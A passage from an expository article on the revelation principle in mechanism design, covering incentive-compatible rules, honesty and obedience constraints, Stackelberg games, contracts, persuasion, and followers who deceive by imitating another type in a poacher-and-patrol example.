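subject to the IC inequalities and, if the follower can refuse, the participation constraints. Here U(f(θ); θ) is her own payoff from the outcome she gives to type θ. If there are finitely many types and outcomes and she can use lotteries, this is a linear program. With ten types and five outcomes, she has only fifty probabilities to choose.

Myerson's trading example shows how much this simplification can achieve. Call the $0 seller and the $100 buyer eager, since they accept the widest range of prices, and the $80 seller and the $20 buyer reluctant. Trade is worthwhile unless both are reluctant. Myerson looks for the best plan that treats the two sides alike. Two eager traders trade at $50. When one is eager and the other reluctant, they trade with probability q, and the eager one makes a profit of y. The reluctant trader takes part only if y is at most 20. An eager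 seller expects ½qy + ½·50 if he is honest and ½q(100 − y) if he poses as reluctant, so he is honest only if

q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

The largest possible q is therefore 5/6, at y = 20. Some worthwhile trades must fail, because otherwise eager traders would always pose as reluctant ones. Considering only symmetric plans does not change this maximum, because the mediator could average any asymmetric plan with its mirror image. By the revelation principle, the limit then applies to every bargaining procedure in which taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the trade, including procedures nobody has tried yet.

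A designer who has found the best truthful rule can look for a more natural game with the same outcome. badger (2014), in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, describes two housemates, Jack and Jill, deciding whether to paint a room for $300. Each values the painting at anything from $0 to $300, with all values equally likely. Ideally, they would paint whenever their values add up to more than $300, but no rule achieves this without a subsidy or forced participation. Under the best truthful rule, they paint only if the values add up to more than $375. Each then pays $150, and the one with the higher value gives the other a third of the difference between their values.

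It would be hard to persuade two housemates to adopt that rule, but a simple game has the same result. Each writes down a bid, they paint if the bids together cover the cost, and they split any excess equally. In equilibrium, each bids $25 plus two thirds of his or her value. If Jack's value is $240 and Jill's is $180, they bid $185 and $145. The excess is $30, so they pay $170 and $130, as they would under the truthful rule.

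### Menus and the taxation principle

A leader with one follower can let him choose from a menu instead of asking for a report. By the *taxation principle*, a rule is truthful if and only if it gives each type his favourite item from some fixed menu. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) states this principle for a seller and a buyer.

A truthful rule can be turned into a menu by listing every outcome that the rule assigns to some report. The IC inequalities ensure that each type likes his own outcome at least as much as anything else on the list. A menu can be turned into a truthful rule by defining f(θ) as type θ's favourite item, since a false report would only get him a different item from the same menu. When a type has two favourites, the menu does not determine which one he takes, so *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) fixes a tie-breaking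 rule before treating menus and direct mechanisms as equivalent.

In pricing problems, the menu is a price list. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, explain how to derive it: find which type buys each quantity, and charge that quantity the price meant for that type. Take the buyers from the previous section whose valuations lie evenly between 0 and 1. The best truthful rule gives type θ a quality of q = 2θ − 1 if θ is above one half, and the envelope formula puts his price at θ² − ¼. Since the type who gets quality q is θ = (1 + q)/2, the price list is

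P(q) = q/2 + q²/4.

A buyer facing this list chooses q to maximise θq − P(q), which gives q = 2θ − 1, so the seller never has to ask about his type.

With several agents, each agent's menu may depend on what the others report but not on his own report. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces this version to Hammond in 1979 and Guesnerie in 1981. In a second-price auction, a bidder whose rival bids 0.6 can either buy the item for 0.6 or get nothing and pay nothing. The direct version of the first-price auction fails this test for dominant strategies because the winner's price depends on his own report.

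### Where the proof uses each assumption

The leader must be able to commit, because in a direct mechanism she learns the follower's exact type before she acts. In the auction, a seller who learns that the winner values the item at 0.8 would like to charge him 0.79 instead of 0.4, and a bidder who expects this will not report 0.8. A leader who cannot commit may therefore do better with a mechanism that reveals less to her.

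Every type must be able to send every message at no cost. The last step of the proof relies on this, since type θ must have been able to send s(θ′) in the old mechanism. Suppose an employer pays more to applicants who pass a test that only skilled people can pass. If she replaces the test with the question "Are you skilled?", everyone will say yes, including the unskilled applicants who could not have passed the test. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, note that the principle can fail when some types cannot pose as others or when lying is costly.

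The definition f(θ) = g(s(θ)) also assumes that the leader can assign any outcome to any report. Suppose that under the old rule type A claims to be type B and gets the outcome meant for B. The truthful version must give that outcome to anyone who reports A. But in a leader-follower game, the outcome includes the follower's own response. When the follower must act as the type he reports, the leader's policy can only list responses that are best for that type. A's response while imitating B may not be best for A, so the leader cannot list it under A. Her best policy may then be one that gives A an incentive to lie.

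A second leader causes a different problem. Martimort and Stole describe the standard proof as one in which the leader removes the options nobody chooses and indexes the rest by type. Removing those options is harmless when there is only one leader, but when there are two, an unchosen option may have deterred the other leader from changing her offer, so removing it can destroy the equilibrium.

The proof also starts from one equilibrium of the old mechanism and ends with one equilibrium of the new one, so the leader has to assume that the agents will play the one she wants. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the leader judges each mechanism by the equilibrium that is best for her.

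In the Bayesian version, the leader also needs to know what the agents believe to work out their strategies. Suppose high values are more common in the auction, so that the chance of a value below v is v². Bidders in a first-price auction would then bid two thirds of their value, and the seller could run the auction without knowing this. But if she ran the direct version and still charged half the report, a bidder with a value of 0.6 would report 0.8.

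Agents may also know things about the situation that are not part of their types. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, the leader wants to match her decision to the second agent's type, but that agent prefers the same decision whatever his type is. The first agent shares the leader's goal and, unlike her, knows which type the second agent is more likely to have, so letting the first agent decide works well. A direct mechanism cannot use his knowledge, because he has only one possible type and so nothing to report. The leader can avoid this problem by counting what the agents know about the prior as part of their types, but their reports then become longer.

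### What does not follow from the theorem

The revelation principle shows what is possible, but it gives no reason to use direct mechanisms in practice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that researchers do not intend direct mechanisms as descriptions of real institutions. As badger notes, people may be unwilling to disclose everything about their preferences, or may not trust the organiser to use the information as promised. However, a direct mechanism saves participants from having to work out a strategy.

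The revelation principle does not imply that people will tell the truth. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that readers often read too much into the principle. Incentive compatibility is necessary for any mechanism to produce a given rule in equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that the rule's outcomes will occur. Honesty is often only one of several equilibria, and Hammond adds that it is not always the most plausible one.

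A truthful rule can also be impractical to run. In an auction of 20 different items, a bidder's type may include a separate value for each of the more than one million combinations of items. In a direct mechanism, the bidder reports all of these values at once, whereas in a mechanism with several steps, the bidder may need to report only those that turn out to matter. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004) that using several steps can reduce the communication and computation from exponential to linear in the size of the problem.

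They also showed that insisting on honesty can leave the leader with a computation she cannot carry out. In one of their constructions, the leader in effect chooses a committee of fixed size from a group in which some pairs of people are feuding. The first agent usually wants one particular committee, but he may be of a type who wants any committee without a feud. The second agent, who reports nothing, prefers a committee with a feud. Under the best truthful rule, the leader must find a feud-free committee for the first agent's unusual type whenever one exists, because otherwise he could get one by claiming it is the one he wants. This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves all large cases quickly.

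If the leader instead gives this type a committee with a feud, her task is easy. The follower can still get a feud-free committee by lying, but he has to find it himself. If he finds one, the outcome is as good as under the best truthful rule, but if one exists and he fails to find it, the two agents' payoffs add up to 2 instead of 1.

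## Followers who both report a type and choose an action

The proof in the previous section assumed that the leader could fix the whole outcome once she had the follower's report. A company that hires a salesperson cannot do this, because it cannot see how hard he works after he signs the contract. It also does not know how experienced he is. Economists call the difficulty of getting people to share information honestly *adverse selection*, and the difficulty of getting them to act as planned when nobody can monitor them *moral hazard*. *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) extended the revelation principle to followers who pose both problems at once.

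### Honesty and obedience

In Myerson's extension, the leader responds to a report by acting herself and recommending an action to the follower. A follower who takes the recommended action is *obedient*, but nothing forces him to take it. The game runs as follows:

1. The leader commits to a rule π. For each report θ′, the rule gives a probability π(x, a; θ′) to each pair of a leader strategy x and a recommendation a.
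2. The follower learns his type θ and reports some type θ′.
3. The leader draws a pair using the probabilities for θ′, plays x and recommends a.
4. The follower sees x and the recommendation, and takes whatever action he likes.

Any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a rule like this under which followers are honest and obedient. Myerson proves this by having the leader simulate the follower's disobedience as well as his lies. Suppose an experienced salesperson claims to be a novice, gets the novice's easy sales target, and takes Fridays off although the company urges him to work all week. In the direct version, he admits his experience, and the company gives him the easy target and recommends that he take Fridays off. As in the original proof, any gain now available to him from lying or disobeying was also available under the old arrangement.

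A rule is incentive compatible in this setting if, for every true type θ and every report θ′,

Σₓ Σₐ π(x, a; θ) V(x, a; θ) ≥ Σₓ Σₐ π(x, a; θ′) max_{a′} V(x, a′; θ).

The left side is what type θ gets by being honest and obedient. The right side is what he gets by reporting θ′ and then choosing his own best action a′ against whatever the leader plays. When θ′ equals θ, the inequality rules out disobedience after an honest report.

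### Why honesty and obedience need a joint test

The maximum on the right side matters because a follower may gain from lying and disobeying together even if he would lose from doing either alone. Suppose the leader can play a or b, the follower can take action 1 or 2, and a follower of type A has these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0 | 1 |

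If the follower reports type A, the leader plays b and recommends action 2. If he reports type B, she plays a and recommends action 1.

A follower of type A gets 1 by reporting his type honestly and following the recommendation. He gets 0 if he reports honestly but takes action 1, and 0.5 if he claims to be type B and follows the recommendation. But he gets 3 if he claims to be type B and then takes action 2. Game theorists call this a *double deviation*. A leader who checked only the first two deviations would wrongly conclude that her rule gave him no reason to deviate.

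To keep type A honest, the leader has to change what she does and not just what she recommends. Action 2 is always better for him, and he always prefers her to play a, so she must play a at least as often after a report of A as after a report of B. (If he had to act as the type he reported, her original rule would work, because posing as type B would get him only 0.5.)

### The linear program

The maximum does not make the leader's problem much harder. If there are finitely many types, strategies and actions, she can work out max_{a′} V(x, a′; θ) in advance for every x and θ, because it does not depend on the probabilities she is choosing. She then chooses π to maximise

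Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₓ Σₐ π(x, a; θ) U(x, a; θ)

subject to the incentive constraints, with the probabilities for each report adding up to 1. Everything is linear in π, so this is still a linear program.

With ten types, five leader strategies and four follower actions, the leader must choose 200 probabilities that satisfy 100 incentive constraints, one for each combination of true type and report. After any report, the follower can respond to the five strategies in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways. One inequality covers them all because the maximum picks out the best response to each strategy.

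### What the follower sees

When nobody has private information, only obedience is left to check. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, notes that incentive-compatible rules then coincide with the *correlated equilibria* that Robert Aumann defined in 1974. He adapts an example of Aumann's with two players, in which the first chooses the row and the second the column:

| | Left | Right |
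|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Bottom and Left give each player 4, but if the second player is going to play Left, the first prefers Top. If they toss a coin and play Top and Left on heads and Bottom and Right on tails, each expects 3. A mediator can raise this to 3⅓ by picking Top–Left, Bottom–Left or Bottom–Right with equal probability and privately telling each player only his own part. If she tells the first player Bottom, he thinks the other is equally likely to play Left or Right, so Top and Bottom are both worth 2.5 to him and he has no reason to disobey. If she tells him Top, he knows the other will play Left, so he prefers Top. The same reasoning applies to the second player.

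The mediator's plan depends on secrecy. If the first player learned that she had picked Bottom–Left, he would switch to Top and get 5 instead of 4. A follower who sees only his recommendation has to choose one action for all the strategies that might lie behind it, so the right side of the incentive constraint becomes

Σₐ max_{a′} Σₓ π(x, a; θ′) V(x, a′; θ).

This is never larger than the original right side, because the follower cannot gain from knowing less. A leader should therefore reveal no more than her recommendation requires.

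### One strategy for each report and recommendation

Myerson's linear program has a variable for every leader strategy, so it cannot handle a leader who has infinitely many, as when she chooses mixed strategies, payment schemes or prices. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, extend his result to any closed convex set of strategies, meaning that the average of two available strategies is also available. They assume that the follower's payoff V is linear in the leader's strategy x, plus a constant, and that the leader's payoff U is concave in x, so that she does at least as well from an average of two strategies as from a lottery between them.

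Under the *succinct revelation principle*, the leader needs at most one strategy for each pair of report and recommended action. With ten types and four actions, she needs at most forty strategies, however many are available.

The proof merges strategies by averaging them. Suppose that when a follower reports type B, the leader tosses a coin to choose between strategies x¹ and x², and recommends action 1 in both cases. Action 1 is type B's best response to either strategy, and it gives him 3 against x¹ and 1 against x². A follower of type A gets 4 from action 1 against x¹, 4 from action 2 against x², and 0 otherwise. If he reports type B, he sees which strategy the leader plays, picks the right action and always gets 4.

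Now let the leader play the average of x¹ and x² instead:

- Type B still gets 2 on average from action 1, which is still his best response.
- Type A now gets only 2 by posing as type B, because neither action suits the average strategy as well as each suited its own.
- The leader does at least as well as before, because her payoff is concave.

The same reasoning works in general, because the best payoff against an average is never more than the average of the best payoffs. It applies only to strategies that come with the same recommendation. If x¹ came with action 1 and x² with action 2, one of those actions might not be the follower's best response to the average. The leader's set of strategies must also be convex. If the leader has only a few separate options, their average may not be one of them.

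### The convex program

The leader still has to choose both the probability π(a; θ) of each recommendation and the strategy x^{a,θ} that goes with it. The problem is awkward to solve directly because her payoff and the constraints contain the product of the two. Gan, Han and colleagues therefore treat the product as a single variable, z^{a,θ} = π(a; θ) x^{a,θ}. The follower's honest payoff is then linear in z and π, his payoff from a lie is a sum of maxima of linear functions, and the leader's objective is concave. The problem is now a *convex program*, in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. The leader recovers her strategy by dividing z by π.

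In a Stackelberg game, zᵢ^{a,θ} is the probability that the leader recommends a and plays action i when the follower reports θ. The incentive constraint is

Σₐ Σᵢ zᵢ^{a,θ} V(i, a; θ) ≥ Σₐ max_{a′} Σᵢ zᵢ^{a,θ′} V(i, a′; θ).

A solver can replace each maximum with a new variable that must be at least as large as every payoff inside it. The problem is then a linear program again.

### Lotteries in Stackelberg games

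The leader's best rule in a Stackelberg game is a mixed policy, which assigns a lottery to each report. Some leaders cannot use one because they cannot ask for reports or because followers would not trust them to run a lottery.

Suppose a leader can inspect, reward or trust a follower, who is equally likely to be lazy or steady. The lazy type can work or shirk, with these payoffs:

| | Works | Shirks |
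|---|---|---|
| **Leader inspects** | 0 | −1 |
| **Leader rewards** | 0 | 4 |
| **Leader trusts** | 0 | 2 |

The steady type gets 1 if the leader trusts him and nothing otherwise. The leader earns 1 if she inspects a lazy follower who works or trusts a steady one, and nothing otherwise. If she knew the follower's type, she would always earn 1.

If she must use one strategy for both types, she can earn at most ½. If she trusts with probability t and inspects otherwise, the lazy type works as long as t is at most ⅓, and she earns ½(1 − t) + ½t = ½. If she always trusts, she also earns ½, all of it from the steady type.

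Suppose the leader can ask a follower for his type and assign one strategy to each possible report. If he says he is lazy, she inspects him. If he says he is steady, she trusts him with probability ⅓ and otherwise inspects him. The lazy type gets 0 whichever type he reports, so he is honest, and she earns ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = ⅔. She cannot trust the steady type more often, because the lazy type would then pose as steady and shirk.

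With a mixed policy, she can always trust the steady type. When a follower reports that he is lazy, she tosses a coin. On heads she inspects him and recommends that he work, and on tails she rewards him and recommends that he shirk. He gets 2 on average, the same as he would get by posing as steady and shirking. She earns ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾.

The lazy follower must learn the result of the toss before he acts. If the leader inspected or rewarded with equal probability without telling him which, shirking would give him 1.5 on average, so he would never work.

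### Contracts and vanishing lotteries

In a contract problem, the follower's action leads to each outcome i with a probability that may depend on his type. The leader sees the outcome but not the action, and her strategy x sets a payment xᵢ for each outcome. If an action produces outcome i with probability Pᵢ and costs the follower c, he gets Σᵢ Pᵢxᵢ − c. The leader gets Σᵢ Pᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢ), where rᵢ is what outcome i is worth to her. Payments cannot be negative, but they have no upper limit.

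Because payments are unlimited, there may be no best rule. Suppose the leader wants to give a skilled follower a gain of 1 that an unskilled one cannot claim. She can pay for an outcome that is worthless to her and that only the skilled can reach, at an effort cost of 2. Paying 3 for it gives him the gain of 1 and wastes 2. If she instead offers him 102 for it with probability 0.01, he gains 0.01 × (102 − 2) = 1 on average, and she expects to pay only 1.02. Offering 1,002 with probability 0.001 lowers her expected payment to 1.002. By continuing to raise the payment and lower the probability, she can bring her expected payment as close to 1 as she likes, but it never reaches 1.

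Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, found that the problem of choosing the best menu of random contracts can lack a solution in this way, and gave an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close. Gan, Han and colleagues reach the same result more simply by solving the convex program with its limiting cases included. If the solution calls for an infinite payment with probability zero, they blend it with a small amount of a rule that the leader can carry out. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, give general conditions under which a best rule exists. Allowing lotteries is a key part of their result.

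Lotteries can help even with *linear contracts*, which simply pay the follower a fixed percentage of what the leader earns. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) shows that menus of lotteries over linear contracts can earn the leader more than any single linear contract.

### Persuasion with type reporting

A leader who controls neither payments nor actions can still influence a follower through what she tells him. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of *Bayesian persuasion*, a sender commits to a rule for revealing information, then observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver updates his beliefs and acts. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) adds a step in which the receiver reports his type. The sender commits to a signalling scheme for each possible report, and the receiver reports before she learns the state.

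Suppose a merchant knows whether a wine is sweet or dry, and both are equally likely. A customer gains 1 from buying the kind he likes and loses 2 from buying the other kind, so he buys only if the chance of a good match is at least two thirds. If the merchant knew that he liked sweet wine, she could recommend every sweet wine and half of the dry ones. Two thirds of the recommended wines would then be sweet, so he would follow her recommendations and buy three times in four.

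Now suppose she has to ask him what he likes, and uses the mirror image of this scheme for anyone who says he likes dry wine. A customer who likes sweet wine gains nothing on average if he tells the truth and follows her advice. If he claims to like dry wine and follows her advice, he loses ¾ on average. But when she thinks he likes dry wine, she advises against buying only if the wine is sweet, so he can gain ¼ on average by lying and buying exactly when she tells him not to.

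If a scheme prevents this double deviation, the merchant sells at most half the time. She can sell that often without asking customers anything, by telling them all the truth about the wine. In other persuasion problems, asking increases the sender's payoff.

If φ^θ(a | ω) is the probability of recommending a in state ω after a report of θ, and p(ω) is the probability of the state, the incentive constraint is

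Σₐ Σ_ω p(ω) φ^θ(a | ω) V(ω, a; θ) ≥ Σₐ max_{a′} Σ_ω p(ω) φ^{θ′}(a | ω) V(ω, a′; θ).

The sender must also ensure that an honest receiver wants to obey each recommendation. Persuasion fits the general model if we treat the receiver's belief after a signal as the leader's strategy x. The sender cannot choose these beliefs freely, because they must average to the prior. Gan, Han and colleagues allow for such restrictions in their program.

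Asking for a report also makes the best scheme much easier to compute. Without reports, each signal must specify an action for every type, so with ten types and four actions the sender may need 4¹⁰ signals, which is over a million. When followers report their types, Castiglioni and colleagues merge all the beliefs that lead the reported type to the same action. Each scheme then needs only four signals, and the menu of ten schemes needs forty.

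They also study several receivers who each choose between two actions and do not affect one another. The best scheme remains easy to compute if the sender's gain from persuading one more receiver grows with the number she has already persuaded. If the gain shrinks, an efficient algorithm can guarantee about 63% of the best payoff, minus an arbitrarily small loss. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

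### Which designs are easy to compute

Restricting the leader to simpler rules usually makes her problem harder. The table below lists the results that Gan, Han and colleagues prove or collect. "Hard" means that no efficient algorithm can get close to the best payoff in every case unless P = NP.

| | One strategy for all types | One strategy for each report | Lotteries with recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
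| **Stackelberg games** | hard | hard | easy |
| **Contracts** | hard | hard | easy to get arbitrarily close |
| **Persuasion** | hard | trivial, since it reveals nothing | easy |

Lotteries help because they let the leader blend rules. If two rules each keep every type honest and obedient, averaging their probabilities gives another rule that does too, because the constraints are linear in the probabilities. Without lotteries, she has to settle on one response from each type and cannot blend two combinations of responses. With ten types and four actions, there are over a million such combinations.

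For Stackelberg games with one strategy for each report, Gan, Han and colleagues prove that finding the leader's best strategies is hard, using a network in which each point is a type. A follower is tempted to pose as any type linked to his own that receives its special strategy. The leader earns 1 from every type that she can safely give its special strategy, so she wants the largest set of points with no links between them, which is hard to find. With n types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share of the best payoff much larger than 1/n unless P = NP.

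For contracts, Castiglioni and colleagues show that finding a good menu without lotteries is hard even with only four outcomes and a fixed number of actions. The best single contract is easy to compute in that case, so offering a menu makes the leader's problem harder unless she can also use lotteries. The best menu without lotteries is easy to compute with only two outcomes or a fixed number of types. With three types and four actions, for example, there are only 64 combinations of responses to check.

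### Games with several stages

Followers may also learn and act more than once. A salesperson might report his experience in January, choose how hard to work, learn in March that a large client is leaving, and report that too. In a direct mechanism for such a game, followers report new information as they get it, and the leader recommends one action at a time.

Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle holds in these games for Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan. But a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats nobody would want to carry out. Economists therefore often prefer *sequential equilibrium*, which requires every player's action to be reasonable even after events the equilibrium rules out, given beliefs that small mistakes could explain. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that the principle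 can fail under this stricter standard.

In their example, an agent we can call Rosa chooses A, B or C and then privately sees a signal, which is equally likely to be n or p. The leader chooses A or B. A second agent, Tom, learns whether the leader's choice matched Rosa's and decides whether to punish her. Rosa gains 1 from a mismatch, loses 1 if Tom punishes her, and loses 3 if she chose C. Tom loses 1 if he punishes her, unless she chose C and saw p, in which case he loses nothing.

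Suppose the leader and Rosa are to match on A half the time and on B half the time, with no punishment. The leader can tell Rosa which one to choose, choose the same one herself, and ask Tom to punish any mismatch. This is a Nash equilibrium, because Rosa gains nothing from a mismatch that brings punishment, and Tom never has to punish her.

For a sequential equilibrium, Tom must also be willing to punish if a mismatch occurs, so he must be sure that Rosa chose C and saw p. A direct mechanism cannot make him sure. The leader can never recommend C, because Rosa would not obey. If Rosa chose C by mistake, she would report whatever made punishment least likely, whichever signal she had seen. So if the leader asked Tom to punish her, Tom would think the chance that she had chosen C and seen p was at most one half.

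Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this by adding one message, a "free pass", in which the leader promises to almost certainly ignore Rosa's later report. Rosa then has no reason to hide a choice of C or a signal of p. If the leader asks Tom to punish a mismatch, he can believe that the leader gave Rosa a free pass by mistake, that Rosa chose C by mistake and honestly reported it along with p, and that the leader then failed to ignore the report. In equilibrium the leader never sends the free pass, but Tom could not hold this belief if the message were unavailable.

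A designer can still use direct mechanisms to work out which outcomes are possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some communication system achieves an outcome in sequential equilibrium exactly when a direct mechanism achieves it in a Nash equilibrium where players report honestly, follow recommendations and never take a *codominated* action. An action is codominated if no belief could justify it, given what the player knows and the assumption that others will avoid codominated actions later. Achieving the outcome in sequential equilibrium may require messages beyond those in the direct mechanism.

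The original principle holds without this change if no agent takes hidden actions, or if no agent has private information. It also holds with only one agent, even if he has private information and takes hidden actions. A leader with a single follower can therefore limit her search to rules under which he reports honestly and obeys, however many stages the game has.

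## Followers who imitate another type

Myerson's rules leave the follower free to choose his action after he reports. A poacher who wants a patrol to mistake him for another type may not have that freedom, because he has to keep striking where the other type would. Gan and colleagues call this *imitative deception*. Having to keep up the imitation makes lying less attractive, because the liar must act on another type's preferences. It also removes a step that the proof of the revelation principle needs, so the leader's best policy may be one that leads followers to lie.

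### The model

As before, the leader's policy lists a strategy x(θ′) and a response j(θ′) for each report θ′, and the response must be a best one for the reported type:

V(x(θ′), j(θ′); θ′) ≥ V(x(θ′), j; θ′) for every action j.

A follower of true type θ who reports θ′ behaves like type θ′ but values the result as type θ, so his payoff is V(x(θ′), j(θ′); θ). He reports the type that maximizes this payoff and breaks ties in the leader's favor.

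The policy is incentive compatible if

V(x(θ), j(θ); θ) ≥ V(x(θ′), j(θ′); θ)

for every θ and θ′. In the previous section, the right side contained a maximum, because a liar could choose his own best action. Here he takes the action listed for the type he reported, so the right side is never larger and is often smaller. Any policy that keeps a free follower honest therefore keeps an imitator honest too. The model also allows policies that are not incentive compatible. The leader then works out which types will lie and counts what she earns from them.

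### The poacher and the patrol

Gan and colleagues illustrate the model with a defender who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. The types differ only in what a successful raid is worth to them, which depends on black-market prices. Each cell below gives the defender's payoff, then type A's, then type B's.

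| | Attack on area 1 | Attack on area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol in area 1** | 1; −1; −1 | −1; 1/3; 1 |
| **Patrol in area 2** | −1; 3; 1 | 0.99; −1; −1 |

If the defender patrols area 1 with probability x, the expected payoffs are:

| | Attack on area 1 | Attack on area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 2x − 1 | 0.99 − 1.99x |
| **Type A** | 3 − 4x | 4x/3 − 1 |
| **Type B** | 1 − 2x | 2x − 1 |

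Suppose she knows she faces type A. He attacks area 1 as long as x is at most 3/4. She wants x as high as possible while he does, so she patrols area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to him, he breaks the tie in her favour by attacking area 1, and she gets 1/2. Type B attacks area 1 only if x is at most 1/2, so against him she divides her time equally. He also gets 0 and attacks area 1, and she gets 0. If she always knew the type, she would average 1/4.

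An honest poacher would soon reveal his type. If the ranger patrolled area 1 three fifths of the time for a trial season, type A would attack area 1, which is worth 0.6 to him, and type B would attack area 2. She could then switch to the best strategy against the type she had seen.

But type A does better by pretending to be type B. In the trial season he attacks area 2 and gets −0.2, which is 0.8 less than he could have had. The defender then divides her time equally and expects an attack on area 1. Type A attacks it and gets 3 − 2 = 1 in every later season, whereas he would have got 0 if he had been honest. One later season is enough to make up for the 0.8 he lost. Type B has no reason to lie, because he would get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by posing as type A. Both types now look like type B, and the defender's average falls from 1/4 to 0.

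She can recover almost all of this by changing one entry in her policy. After a report of B, she still divides her time equally, but the listed response becomes an attack on area 2. This is also a best response for type B, since both areas are worth 0 to him. It costs her very little, because her payoff from type B falls from 0 to 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005. For type A it changes everything. If he poses as type B, he must now attack area 2, where a successful raid is worth only 1/3 to him, and he gets 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3. (Gan and colleagues give this payoff as −1, but their matrices make it −1/3, and he prefers honesty either way.) He reports truthfully and gets 0, and the defender earns

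½ · ½ + ½ · (−0.005) = 1/4 − 1/400 = 0.2475.

She does not need type B to break a tie in her favor. If she patrols area 1 with probability 0.501, he strictly prefers area 2.

The strong Stackelberg convention, which breaks ties in the leader's favour, would have ruled out this policy. Against a known type B, the defender prefers that he attack area 1. But if another type may imitate B, she should choose B's response partly for its effect on the imitator.

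No policy without lotteries does better. A poacher who reports B is never worth more than 0 to the defender, so she can profit only from one who reports A, attacks area 1 and finds it patrolled more than half the time. Type B will not make that report, because it would give him a negative payoff and honesty never does. Type A will make it only if the response listed for B is an attack on area 2. If it were an attack on area 1, she would have to patrol that area at most half the time to make it a best response for type B, and type A would prefer this. So she must accept an attack on area 2 from type B, which costs her at least 0.005. (With a lottery, she could have those who report B attack area 1 one time in four, which would save a little of that cost and leave type A just willing to be honest.)

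### What an honest policy guarantees

The defender's policy in the poacher game happens to be incentive compatible. As the first section explained, the leader always has an incentive-compatible policy, because she can assign her Bayesian Stackelberg strategy x\* to every report, along with the reported type's best response j(x\*; θ).

In symbols, for any two types θ and θ′,

V(x\*, j(x\*; θ); θ) = max_j V(x\*, j; θ) ≥ V(x\*, j(x\*; θ′); θ).

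The first expression is type θ's payoff from being honest and the last is its payoff from imitating θ′, so no type gains by lying. The best IC policy therefore does at least as well as x\*.

In the poacher game, the best IC policy earns the defender 0.2475, while the best single strategy for both types earns her 0, which she gets by dividing her time equally between the areas. If she patrols area 1 more than half the time but no more than three quarters, type A still attacks area 1 but type B moves to area 2, and her average payoff is −0.005(1 − x). Beyond three quarters, both types attack area 2 and she does much worse.

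### What it costs to trust reports

A leader who plays the strong Stackelberg strategy for whatever type the follower reports can do much worse than one who ignores reports. Gan and colleagues show this with a game in which the two types are again equally likely. Each cell gives the payoffs of the leader, type A and type B, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
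|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays 1** | 1; 0; 0.2 | 0; 0.2; 0 |
| **Leader plays 2** | 0; 0.8; 1 | ε; 1; 0.8 |

Type A always prefers action 2 and type B always prefers action 1. Against a known type A, the leader would play 2 and earn ε, and against a known type B, she would play 1 and earn 1. If she trusts reports, type B gets 0.2 by reporting honestly and 0.8 by posing as type A and playing 2, so he lies and she earns only ε. If she plays 1 whatever the follower reports, she earns 0 from type A and 1 from type B, or 1/2 on average.

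With ε at 0.01, trusting the report divides her payoff by 50, and this factor grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The factor is large because her payoff from trusting is close to zero, but the amount she loses is always less than 1/2. In the poacher game, trusting leaves the defender with exactly 0, so the ratio is undefined and the loss of about 1/4 is more useful.

The follower can also gain a great deal by misreporting. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower feign any payoffs he likes instead of choosing from a list of types. In one example, he can either help produce a prize of 1 or take a safe alternative worth α to him and nothing to the leader. If he helps, the leader keeps the prize with a probability she has committed to, and he gets it the rest of the time. When α is 0.01, she can keep the prize 99%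 of the time and he will still help. But if he behaves as though his alternative were worth 0.99, like an employee who invents a generous offer from a rival firm, she has to give him the prize 99% of the time to get his help. This raises his expected payoff from 0.01 to 0.99 and reduces hers from 0.99 to 0.01.

He loses nothing by keeping up this pretence. He claims that his alternative is nearly as good as the leader's offer, but he never has to take it, because he accepts her offer, which he truly prefers. Similarly, a type A poacher who deceives a trusting patrol loses nothing, because the attack on area 1 that the defender expects from type B is also his own favourite. Under the defender's better policy, the attack expected from type B is no longer the one that type A prefers.

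### When deception helps both sides

A leader can also gain from being deceived. Gan and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player commits first. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An honest follower defects whatever the leader does, so the leader defects too and both get −2. Suppose the follower instead convinces her that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to him rather than −1. She then expects him to cooperate if she does, so she commits to cooperating. He cooperates too, and both get −1.

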